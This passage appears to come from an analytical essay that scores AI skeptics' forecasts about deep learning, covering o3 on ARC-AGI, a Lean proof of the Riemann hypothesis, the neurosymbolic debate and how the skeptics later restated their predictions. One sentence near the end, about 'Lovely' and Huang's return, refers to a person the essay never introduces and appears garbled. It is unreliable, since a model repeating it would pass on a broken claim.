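| Piekniewski, 2018: a bigger AlexNet won't give proportionately better image recognition | Survives | Survives | Refuted | Network |
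| Piekniewski, 2018: self-driving cars need a different paradigm | Survives | Refuted in mapped areas | Survives | Network |
| Marcus, February 2020: reasoning won't emerge from larger training corpora | Survives | Refuted | Refuted | Scaling |
| LeCun, October 2023: more size and data won't fix weak reasoning | Survives | Refuted | Refuted | Scaling |
| LeCun, January 2022: no text-trained model will learn that an object moves with its table | Survives narrowly | Refuted | Refuted | None; he exempted training beyond text |
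| LeCun, March 2023: auto-regressive models can't eliminate errors in long answers | Survives | Refuted where a computer can check the answer | Survives | Network |

Chollet's claim did worst because his example was so specific. In 2021 OpenAI trained a GPT model further on public code and called it Codex. On a test of short functions described in English, it got 29% right on the first attempt. Today's coding agents build whole applications, but they were trained with reinforcement learning and run their code as they work. The network's design doesn't support his claim either, because Codex was a transformer, which is still a chain of smooth transformations, the feature he blamed.

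The scores for the two claims about reasoning depend on whether a prompt counts as an addition. In 2022 Google researchers gave PaLM, a model trained only to predict text, a few worked examples with the steps written out. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57% without any change to the model itself. The table counts the prompt as an addition, so both claims hold under the scaling rule. One could reasonably argue that scaling had produced the ability and the examples only brought it out.

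Under the scaling rule, LeCun's claim about the table stands only on a technicality. Early text-only versions of ChatGPT could answer his question, but their training had also included human ratings of their answers. The raters are unlikely to have taught the model what happens to an object on a moving table. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, using neural networks, detailed maps and conventional software rather than the predictive system Piekniewski proposed.

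Of the seven claims, one fails at least in part under the scaling rule, six under the network rule, and five under the symbol rule. A scorer who chooses the rule after seeing the outcomes can therefore reach almost any overall result. It is fairer to score each claim under the rule closest to its author's own exception. On that basis, Piekniewski's claim about AlexNet and the two claims about reasoning survive, and the other four fail at least in part.

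Forecasts by the skeptics' opponents should be scored by the same rules. Hinton said in November 2020 that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything." That forecast is still unresolved, and systems that call code interpreters support it only if tools count as part of deep learning. A scorer who treats tools as a new idea when judging Marcus has to do the same when judging Hinton.

### o3 and the ARC-AGI test

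Chollet designed the ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Making language models bigger barely raised their scores on ARC-AGI. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. GPT-4 scored close to 0, despite using about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. The model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took 172 times as much compute.

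ARC Prize puts the cost of the two runs at $2,680 and $456,000. The extra 12 points therefore cost about $38,000 per additional puzzle, while people solve the puzzles for roughly $5 each. The dollar figures are rough because ARC Prize has changed the price it assumes. For the cheaper run on a separate set of 400 public puzzles, it first published a cost of $6,677 (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*) and later listed $66,772.

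Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's analysis, said that putting more compute into GPT-4 could not have produced o3's scores. He concluded, "Further progress is about new ideas." In his view, an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs and fetches the one that best fits the prompt, so it fails when a puzzle needs a new combination of them. He suggested that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, probably with another model evaluating them, and that each chain acts as a program written in ordinary language. He called this speculation because OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked.

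Under the scaling rule, o3 is good evidence that something beyond pure scaling was needed to do this well at the time. However, some of the gain may have come from extra data, because OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. A generous scorer might also count using more computing time per question as scaling, but that can't explain most of the result. The model scored 75.7% before its compute was increased 172-fold, and that increase, about seven and a half doublings, added an average of only 1.6 points per doubling.

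The result under the network rule is unclear because OpenAI didn't disclose enough about o3's design. Under the symbol rule, o3 counts against the idea that a system needs explicit symbols to do well on ARC-AGI. Chollet stressed that its programs were natural-language instructions rather than executable code. He saw this as a weakness, since o3 couldn't run them to check whether they worked. Yet according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, the previous best score was 53%, from a system that did use a code interpreter. The researcher Jeremy Berman built it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a search method modelled on evolution.

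Marcus nevertheless cited o3 as support for his view in an essay titled *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. He and Chollet could both be right if they were describing different systems. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 could write and run Python code, and OpenAI confirmed that it was not the version ARC Prize had tested.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

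The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

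Lean's core program, the kernel, checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules and rejects any that doesn't follow. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools also confirmed that Alpöge had proved the right statement.

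A neural network wrote the proof in a symbolic language, and a symbolic program checked it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but emphasised how much it depended on other resources. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have done it alone. The proof also relied on Lean, which Marcus calls a symbolic AI system, and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written in Lean.

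We can judge how much each part contributed by asking what would have happened without it. Lean and Mathlib had existed for years without producing a proof, so symbolic tools were not enough on their own. Without Lean, Claude might still have found the main argument, but hardly anyone could have trusted it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Four months earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet create a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text.

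By LeCun's formula for compounding errors, if each line carried the same independent risk of error and no error could be corrected, Claude would have needed an error rate of about one line in 25 million to have an even chance of getting all 17 million right. It doesn't need to be nearly that accurate with Lean, which rejects faulty steps so that the model can try again. LeCun was right that long answers give a model more chances to go wrong, but an auto-regressive model can still produce a very long correct answer when a program can check each part.

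The proof therefore supports a narrow version of the claim that symbols are needed, namely that a neural network benefits greatly from a symbolic checker when it has to produce a very long argument without mistakes. It doesn't show that the network needed symbols to have the ideas. An earlier result about the Riemann zeta function, the function at the centre of the hypothesis, suggests that it didn't. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote up its findings as a paper, which Alpöge and a colleague examined while Claude worked with another member of staff on a Lean version. Claude seems to have made that discovery before anyone used Lean to check it. A proper test would repeat the search for the Riemann proof without giving Claude a checker.

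The proof can't settle the claims about general intelligence either. Marcus argues that formal checking is straightforward in mathematics and difficult almost everywhere else, so the method may not transfer to medicine or business. He compares the result to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and led to little else. His point about checking is strong, but the comparison is weaker because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers questions on almost any subject.

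### Is tool use neurosymbolic?

Marcus's broader argument concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software with Claude. Like other coding agents, it surrounds the model with ordinary code, called a harness, that supplies the model with files and runs the commands it outputs. In April 2026, after the harness's source code leaked, Marcus's *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* drew attention to one 3,167-line component. By his account, much of it is a large set of if-then rules, with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nesting, that the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised at once. In another post he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code. He concluded that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

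He was using this broad definition before he applied it to Claude Code. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, his 2022 reply to Browning and LeCun, he wrote that any system that uses both symbols and neural networks is a hybrid "by any reasonable standard". He had already counted AlphaGo as one, and in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024) he added two DeepMind systems for mathematics. Others use the word in a similar way. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) calls the definition "blurry" but includes a system in which a language model turns a question into Python code, runs the code and interprets the result.

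Critics reply that Marcus is relabelling ordinary tool use. A post on Backlist points out that language models have used such "neurosymbolic techniques" since at least 2021, with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web. This is a serious problem for the 2022 forecast, because OpenAI announced WebGPT three months before Marcus wrote that the field would very likely need to revisit symbols. If calling a search engine meets his condition, developers had met it before he stated it. Marcus even wrote in that essay that GPT-3 can't "integrate information from basic web searches", without mentioning WebGPT.

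Another reply, which is partly true, is that neural network researchers had long expected networks to use external symbols. Marcus's own 2018 paper lists several projects from 2016 that connected neural networks to external memory or program-like operations. In 2022 Browning and LeCun, who thought a network could learn symbolic manipulation, wrote that everyone in deep learning agreed it was necessary for human-like AI. But Marcus could point to strong evidence against this reply. In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had called for new paradigms to replace the rule-based manipulation of symbols, and Hinton compared symbols to the aether, which physicists once wrongly believed in. As late as 2025, Scientific American reported that LeCun considered neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, and that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thought adding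 hand-made symbolic parts was "probably a mistake".

Much of the disagreement is about where the symbols are. They can be in the code around the model, in a tool the model calls, or in the model's own reasoning. Symbols in the surrounding code can't be enough to make a system neurosymbolic. Marcus wrote in 2022 that symbol manipulation is the basis of virtually all software, and every neural network runs inside software. If surrounding code were enough, AlexNet would have been neurosymbolic in 2012 and no result could count against him. The component he singled out from Claude Code mostly counts as surrounding code, unless removing it would make the system much worse at reasoning.

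Tools are a better case, because a code interpreter does work that the model would otherwise do less reliably. They also fit the stricter description that Belle and Marcus use in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, which is the integration of neural networks with symbolic reasoning. But Marcus suggested in 2022 that a useful hybrid would take more than attaching a fixed symbolic module to a neural network. Today's coding agents are closer to that simple arrangement than to a deep merger, though training a model to use tools well involves more than attaching them.

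There is little evidence that tools explain the gains. Marcus's post on Claude Code doesn't compare Claude Code with the same model in a simpler harness. Progress on WeirdML, which allows no outside tools, showed no measured speed-up. That gives him a little support, though models kept improving on it.

### What would have counted against each claim

A claim that deep learning has a limit is more useful when its author says what result would refute it. Hardly any of these authors did, so the table lists the most natural refuting result for each claim that lacks one.

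| Claim | Result that would count against it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet, 2017: no code from product descriptions | A deep learning model that writes the code | None; it has happened, at least for short programs |
| Marcus, 2020, and LeCun, October 2023: size and data alone won't produce good reasoning | A model trained only to predict text that reasons well about unfamiliar problems | Leading models now have further training |
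| LeCun, January 2022: the object on the table | A text-only model that answers many reworded versions correctly | He didn't define "learn" |
| Browning and LeCun, 2022: language alone won't approximate human intelligence | A text-only model that matches people across most mental work | Leading laboratories also train on images |
| LeCun, February 2023: auto-regressive models are an off-ramp | Such a model reaching human level without a separate planner | Written reasoning might count as a planner |
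| The Conversation, 2023: no humanlike understanding without a body | None given | Correct answers don't count as understanding |
| Marcus, 2018 and 2022: general intelligence needs more than deep learning | A generally intelligent network that never used symbolic tools, even in training | A network might have learned symbols for itself |

The last difficulty is the most serious for Marcus. In 2022 he sorted systems into those with symbol manipulation built in, those that can learn it, and those that can't. He put the neural networks of the time in the last group, with some caveats, and noted that Google's Minerva still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. A good test would be to train a network without symbolic tools and see whether it can reliably multiply numbers far longer than any in its training data. If it can, symbol manipulation doesn't have to be built in.

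But he also wrote that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". By that definition, a network that passes the test has learned to use symbols, so its success wouldn't refute the claim that AI needs them, while a failure would seem to support it. To make the claim testable, Marcus would have to say in advance what researchers would need to find inside a successful network to conclude that it wasn't using symbols. He still holds that general intelligence requires much more than tools. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he lists better world models, reasoning about time and space, and the ability to extract structure from raw data as further breakthroughs that he expects to take at least a decade.

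## How the skeptics later described their forecasts

The scores so far are based on what the skeptics originally wrote. Several have since explained what they meant, and some of their explanations would change the scores. Authors usually know better than anyone else what they meant, but people who know how things turned out are unreliable at recalling what they used to expect, even when they have nothing to defend.

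### How people remember their own predictions

Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974) asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which outcomes they believed had happened. About 120 students completed every stage.

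About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, but with so few students, that difference falls just short of statistical significance. Only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had to events that hadn't happened, a share that could easily be due to chance.

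According to the lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, a student who had said 30% would remember saying about 65% if the event happened and about 26% if it didn't. When the event happens, the squared-error score used earlier for Marcus's "may" is 0.49 for a 30% forecast, which is worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss, and 0.12 for the remembered 65%.

Skeptics who believe that the slowdown arrived are likely to remember their forecasts as firmer than they were. Opponents who have watched AI improve for years will probably also overestimate how confidently they expected that improvement.

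People who score other people's forecasts are also prone to hindsight bias. The Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999), part of the CIA, describes an experiment in which people read a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas that began in 1814. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who had learned that the British won gave it 57%. Asking people to answer as if they didn't know the result made little difference, and warning them about the bias didn't remove it. The center suggests asking, "If the opposite outcome had occurred, would I have been surprised?"

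The center's own account also shows why a scorer should go back to the earliest text. It says that the students' bias grew with time for both kinds of event. In Fischhoff and Beyth's 1974 report it shrank for events that hadn't happened, from 64% of students after two weeks to 51% after several months. (The center cites the version published in 1975, which may differ.)

Unlike the students, the skeptics can reread their forecasts, which are still online. So when a skeptic's restatement differs from the original text, selective reading is a more likely explanation than forgetting.

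### Six defences

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts on world politics for predictions and questioned them again once the outcomes were known. Those who had been right rated their confidence in their original reading of the situation between 6.5 and 7.6 out of 9, depending on the topic, while those who had been wrong rated theirs between 6.3 and 7.1, so being wrong had hardly lowered their confidence.

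In 1988, some experts predicted that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. When it didn't, they pointed out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. Tetlock found five such defences, and the experts who relied on them most after a failed prediction tended not to revise their beliefs. He also warned against treating every defence as an excuse, because any of them, including the one about the coup, can be correct.

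The table lists Tetlock's five defences as a checklist and adds a sixth. His experts had answered set questions, which made it harder for them to dispute what they had predicted. The examples in the table are invented.

| Defence | Example | When it is fair |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | "I meant scaling alone, and they added something else." | The original forecast named the condition |
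| Something unexpected intervened | "A rescue by one rich investor postponed the crash." | The event was hard to foresee and big enough to matter |
| It almost happened | "One more failed training run would have stalled the field." | Independent evidence shows how close it came |
| It will still happen | "I was only wrong about the timing." | The forecast had no date, or its author accepts a miss on the date |
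| Nobody can predict such things | "Technology always surprises us." | The author was equally cautious beforehand |
| I meant something else | "I was writing about the destination, not the speed." | The original wording supports that meaning |

Opponents of the skeptics use these defences too. In 2016 Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. In 2025 he told The New York Times by email that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and that he had spoken too broadly because he meant only image analysis. The first defence is fair because he admits he got the timing wrong. The second is weaker because he had also told people to stop training radiologists, whose job includes more than reading images.

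### Marcus grades his essay

On 10 March 2024, exactly two years after publishing "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Marcus graded the essay in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress", such as GPT-4, but wrote that this was "not really what the paper was about". He said the essay was about obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling would not be enough.

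That describes the essay's main subject accurately, but the report card is selective. Marcus went through about twenty of the essay's statements and marked nearly all of them as still true or still open, and none as wrong. He graded the statement that the scaling laws might not hold forever but skipped the next sentence in Nautilus, the forecast of a slowdown that "we may already be running into scaling limits". He then graded a sentence from the following paragraph. Someone who read only the report card would not learn that the essay had forecast a slowdown.

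At least one of his marks is also too generous. He said that self-driving cars still had "no commercial rollout", but Waymo had been charging passengers for driverless rides in Phoenix since 2020.

Near the end of the list, Marcus wrote that Gates, LeCun, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had all recognised that "a plateau might be coming". He introduced a remark by Hassabis as echoing the essay's "central thrust". This is hard to reconcile with the post's opening. If rapid progress is irrelevant to the essay, so is a plateau, unless Marcus meant a plateau in pure scaling alone, which he didn't say.

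Marcus later wrote that he would change little in the essay apart from updating the examples and "slightly softening the title", to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all of them. Softening the title is a significant concession, because it had no hedge and he doubted that many people had read any further. But his clarification doesn't quite match the essay either, because it gives "wall" a third meaning, uneven progress, which is different from both a slowdown and a ceiling.

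### Taking credit for a slowdown

By the end of 2024, reports of disappointing training runs had made it respectable to talk about slowing progress. Marcus's interview with Leah Hoffmann in Communications of the ACM, *Not on the Best Path*, seems to date from about then, because he mentions the 2024 Nobel Prize for AlphaFold as recent. He told her that when he coined the phrase "diminishing returns", everybody dismissed him and replied that the field had scaling laws and would just get more data. That reply makes sense only if people took him to be forecasting weaker returns from scaling. Marcus said in the interview that recent results had proved him right, and he didn't object that people had misunderstood him.

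Marcus's claim to have coined the phrase "diminishing returns" is wrong. He had opened his 2018 paper with Chollet's remark about "diminishing returns territory", and Kaplan and colleagues had applied the phrase to language models in 2020. He can fairly claim to have used it to warn about language models before most people took that warning seriously.

In *Five ways in which the last 3 months* (February 2025), Marcus argued that recent events had vindicated the essay. He listed "anticipating the slowing of pure LLMs" (large language models) among its successes, but admitted that it "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work". Deep Research, which OpenAI had just released, searches the web and writes long reports on what it finds. The admission matters because anyone who had extended the essay's complaint about GPT-3 and web searches to later systems would have been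 badly wrong.

The credit for anticipating a slowdown is harder to accept. The essay did warn of one, but it used the word "already" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, the largest leap of the period. Marcus called GPT-4 "one more huge advance" and wrote that in 2022 he had been agnostic about how many more leaps there would be. This may be true, since the essay gives no number. If he was agnostic, though, the essay was equally consistent with no leaps, one leap or five, and it deserves no credit if the count turns out to be one. He conceded that the essay "didn't specifically say" there would be exactly one more leap. Six months later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored well above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index.

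Marcus also wrote that he had published the essay "too soon", because "the world wasn't ready for what I had to say". He was blaming his readers rather than admitting that the word "already" was an error in timing.

### Neither revenue nor upper limits

In a post on X on 9 May 2026, Marcus (2026) complained that many people misremembered the essay or had never read it. He said it argued that scaling language models alone would not lead to AGI and that developers would need to start including symbolic tools. He described it as "neither about revenue or AI's potential upper limits" and called its substance "100% correct".

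Both denials are accurate. Marcus didn't discuss what AI companies would earn in the essay. The closest he came was one sentence warning that tens of billions of dollars invested in scaling could be wasted if scaling didn't produce safe self-driving cars. He also didn't set a limit on AI as a whole, and he ended the essay hopeful about hybrid systems.

The positive half of his summary is narrower than the original. In 2022 he wrote about deep learning in general, with examples from radiology, driving and photo tagging as well as language, and said it would turn out to be "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI requires. By February 2025 he described his target as "adding more data and compute to extant LLM architectures", and restated one of the essay's central claims as "we would need new techniques besides pure LLMs".

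This difference affects the score. If a company built a generally intelligent system from a language model and a great deal of reinforcement learning, with no symbolic tools, the 2022 claim would be wrong, because nearly all of the system's abilities would come from deep learning. The restated claim would still be right, because reinforcement learning goes beyond pure scaling. The May 2026 post restores the part about symbols, so it is closer to the essay than the February 2025 version, but it still replaces deep learning with language models.

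### Can both accounts be right?

Marcus's claim to have predicted a slowdown is consistent with his denial that he forecast one if the two statements are about different things. Returns from pure scaling could fall while the field keeps advancing by other means. On that reading, Marcus is taking credit for predicting "the slowing of pure LLMs" and saying that a slowdown of the whole field was "not really what the paper was about."

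But on this reading, he made a dated claim about the method. Marcus said in a 2026 podcast with the investor Jim Chanos that pure scaling had run its course by about 2024, according to Long Yue's Chinese-language report, *“AI空头”思考* (roughly, "How the AI bears think"). By his own dating, the essay was about two years early. He could fairly say that he was right about the direction and wrong about the timing, as Hinton did about radiology. He has come close to saying this, but he doesn't call "already" a mistake in any of the four accounts.

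A skeptic who hedged a forecast should get less blame if it was wrong, but also less credit if it was right. If he remembers the same forecast as a mild warning when discussing 2022 and as a firm prediction when discussing 2024, he gets the benefit of the hedge without the reduced credit. This need not be dishonest, since the students in Fischhoff and Beyth's study misremembered their own probability estimates in the same way with no reputation at stake.

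The center's question about surprise can be applied to Marcus by supposing that AI progress had stopped in 2022. He probably wouldn't have said then that the essay wasn't about progress, since in the report card he cited even the prospect of a plateau in the essay's favour.

### The turn to money

In August 2023 Marcus began to make a different kind of forecast, about revenue. In *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?*, he wrote that the revenue from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) "isn't there yet, and might never come". It was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions of dollars, while investors were valuing companies as if markets worth trillions would follow. He doubted that OpenAI could live up to its $29 billion valuation, and wrote that the whole field, at current valuations, "could come to a fairly swift end".

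Eleven days later, Marcus described this forecast in stronger terms. In *The Rise and Fall of ChatGPT?* he said it might be too soon to declare victory on his "bet that ChatGPT will turn out to be a dud". The first essay's title was a question, and its text was full of "might" and "could". By November 2026, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, he was again describing it as a warning that generative AI "might" be a dud. A scorer should use the first essay's milder wording.

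Marcus based his financial forecast on his older claim of a technical ceiling. He reasoned that if nobody can fix hallucinations, the confident-sounding false statements that language models produce, generative AI probably won't earn a trillion dollars a year. In an undated post, he granted that AI could become a trillion-dollar annual market, but said this would require "something new", meaning AI that people can rely on.

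It is still a new forecast. It has a different subject, different evidence would test it, and Marcus made it while continuing to defend the old one. But he has counted its successes towards the 2022 essay, which is a mistake. In February 2025 he listed competition on price as the fifth way events had vindicated the essay, calling it a consequence that he "didn't really spell out" until later. He reasoned that if scaling ran out, rival companies would all reach the same point and have to compete on price. But a price war can also break out while models are improving quickly, if rivals copy each other's methods, so it doesn't show that scaling has run out. In 2026 Marcus in effect corrected this by saying that the essay wasn't about revenue.

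Judged separately, the financial forecasts have a mixed record. The doubt about revenue looks poor. Fortune reported in December 2026, in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, more than fifty times the upper end of Marcus's figure for the whole field in 2023. The doubt about the $29 billion valuation looks equally poor, since by May 2026 people were talking about a valuation of a trillion dollars. Revenue of a trillion dollars a year remains far off, so that part is still open.

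His forecast about competition was much more accurate. By his account, the article he wrote right after the "dud" essay predicted that no company would have much of a technical advantage, that OpenAI would lose its lead, and that price wars would make it hard to profit. In the podcast with Chanos, he said that the price of using a model had since fallen by three or four orders of magnitude. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

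In November 2026, Marcus also conceded that he "didn't get *everything* right", because inflated valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. It counts in his favour that he volunteered this, since he hadn't given a date for their collapse in the "dud" essay and no scorer could have counted this as an error from the text alone.

Marcus then came close to declaring the AI bubble over. In October 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, wrote that stock market listings at a trillion dollars or more might still happen, "but it probably shouldn't". That is a judgement about what investors ought to do, so no outcome could refute it. In the November post, he wrote that Anthropic had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion and would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. Three days before Anthropic's listing, Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man?*, wrote that it "pretty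 much looks like game over for the current AI bubble", though he declined to predict whether enough people would buy the company's shares.

Investors did buy the shares, which rose 17% on the first day, 19 November, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The offer price therefore implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, almost exactly Marcus's figure. The shares fell below the offer price within a week. But by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune, which implies a valuation of roughly $2.2 trillion.

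Two weeks of share prices can't show whether AI is a bubble, but one of Marcus's reasons for expecting it to end has already weakened. He had argued that Nvidia, the chip maker that was financing many AI companies, would stop after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left. By 1 December Lovely was giving television interviews about Huang's return. If funding holds up, Marcus could fairly say that Huang's return was an unexpected event that changed the outcome, because he had named Huang's absence as a cause beforehand.

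### LeCun's deadline and Chollet's timeline

LeCun has mostly repeated his forecasts rather than reinterpreted them, but he has pushed back the deadline for one. According to an attendee's notes, he said in May 2023 that within five years nobody in their right mind would use auto-regressive models. In January 2025, TechCrunch reported, he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the current kind of language model would last three to five years. He added that within five years nobody in their right mind would use them, "at least not as the central component of an AI system".

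The first version has a deadline of May 2028 and the second, made twenty months later, has a deadline of January 2030, so the deadline moved back by as much time as had passed. The new condition makes the forecast easier to satisfy, because people could go on using language models everywhere as long as something else was the central component. But the earlier wording comes from someone else's notes, and LeCun may have included the condition then too, since he had exempted transformers within larger systems in February 2023. It is fairest to keep both forecasts and score each by its own date. LeCun has also acted on his view, leaving Meta after announcing in November 2025 that he would start a company to develop world models.

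Chollet publicly shortened his forecast. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years, by ending open publication of leading research and drawing attention away from everything except language models. OpenAI then released its reasoning models, and in the summer of 2025 Chollet told Patel that his estimate of the time remaining until general intelligence had fallen from about ten years to about five. He said this was because AI systems had begun to adapt to unfamiliar problems as they worked on them, which he had long said ordinary language models could not do.

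This fits the first defence on the checklist. Chollet had always made an exception for models that work more like programs, and he regards reasoning models as a step in that direction. His revised timeline is also a forecast about speed that people can score around 2030. His 2017 claim about turning product descriptions into code is still wrong, though, because it had failed for short programs before reasoning models existed.

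### A skeptic who changed his mind

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, conceded more than any of the other skeptics. In The Economist in June 2022, he called GPT-3's answers to nonsense questions "cluelessly clueless". He and a colleague had asked it, for example, when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it gave a date in 2016.

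A year later he told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim that machines with human-level intelligence had once seemed so distant that he hadn't worried about them. Since then, computers had achieved one goal after another that he had thought out of their reach. He called it traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He didn't say that people had misread him or that he had only been wrong about the timing.

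Hofstadter's remarks about GPT-3 were present-limit claims, and they are still true of that model. The belief he abandoned was about how far away human-level AI was, and no system has yet reached that level by an agreed standard. A scorer can therefore record that he changed his mind, but not that his forecast was wrong.

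## How opponents described the forecasts, and the charge of goalpost-moving

The best-known replies to Marcus's 2022 essay were jokes. Marcus (2025) reports in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that Altman wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, posted a picture of the essay's title made with DALL-E 2, the company's image generator. Marcus recalls with amusement in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* that the picture mangled the words. On 7 May 2022 LeCun wrote on Facebook that AI wasn't hitting a wall, and that cars with AI driving assistance "aren't hitting walls, or anything else either". Musk was still circulating a meme on the subject in June 2024.

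Brockman, LeCun and Musk were making fun of the essay's title. Altman's sentence mentions only a type of person, not the essay. His manner had changed little by 2025, when he told Marcus that he respected his "commitment to the bit", according to Futurism's *Gary's Jawed*. None of the jokes addressed symbols or comprehension, which take up most of the essay. But Marcus also embellished what his opponents had said. In a 2023 comment, he wrote that Altman had attacked him "for saying deep learning was not bringing us AGI", though the joke he quotes doesn't mention AGI.

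Ten days after the Facebook joke in which he denied that AI was slowing down, LeCun agreed that scaling alone had a limit. He was joining a debate about Gato, a DeepMind model that could caption images, play video games and control a robot arm. In a post reproduced in *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (Choe, 2022), he wrote that scaling up was "necessary but not sufficient" and that "we are still missing some fundamental concepts". The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* adds that he listed several abilities machines still lacked, such as breaking a complex task into subtasks, and said nobody could predict how long the work would take.

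### A reply to the argument

Browning and LeCun answered the essay's argument in June 2022 in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. They thought that a network could learn to manipulate symbols from examples and that building in a separate module would force all reasoning through an unnecessary bottleneck.

Browning and LeCun used DALL-E as an example. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. They wrote that Marcus would take this as evidence that the system didn't grasp how the parts of a sentence fit together. He saw the mistake as a wall, while many deep learning researchers saw it as a hurdle, which might be large or small. Browning and LeCun also dismissed the idea of building human-like intelligence "just by scaling up", so they agreed with Marcus about pure scaling.

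However, they introduced him as having argued that deep learning "is incapable of further progress", which the essay doesn't say. In his reply that summer, Marcus wrote that he had never expected an end to progress "of any sort on any problem whatsoever", and had argued only that deep learning on its own was the wrong tool for certain jobs, such as reasoning. His correction is accurate, although it leaves out the hedged forecast of a slowdown. He published it before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, so he can't have invented the ceiling reading in response to them.

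### The case for holding Marcus to his title

The opponents still have a good case. The title "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" is itself a claim about the present, and most people who saw it never read the essay. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year and four days after the essay was published. By Marcus's own account, the company had demonstrated the model to Bill Gates in August 2022, only five months after publication.

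A reader made this case in the comments under Marcus's November 2023 post, in which Marcus described the essay as suggesting "that deep learning might be approaching a wall". The reader replied that GPT-4 was a significant advance, so deep learning had not hit a wall in 2022. The reader added that the new wording was easier to defend but weak, because it didn't specify how far away the wall was.

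The reader was right that "approaching a wall" is the phrase from Marcus's 2018 paper, and that both the title and the "already" of 2022 are stronger. The people who mocked the title were therefore answering something Marcus had said, and they were right about it. But they were wrong to act as if this also refuted the essay's claims about a ceiling.

### What the proponents forecast

Proponents usually forecast that a method will reach some level or that progress won't slow. These claims can be just as vague as skeptics' forecasts.

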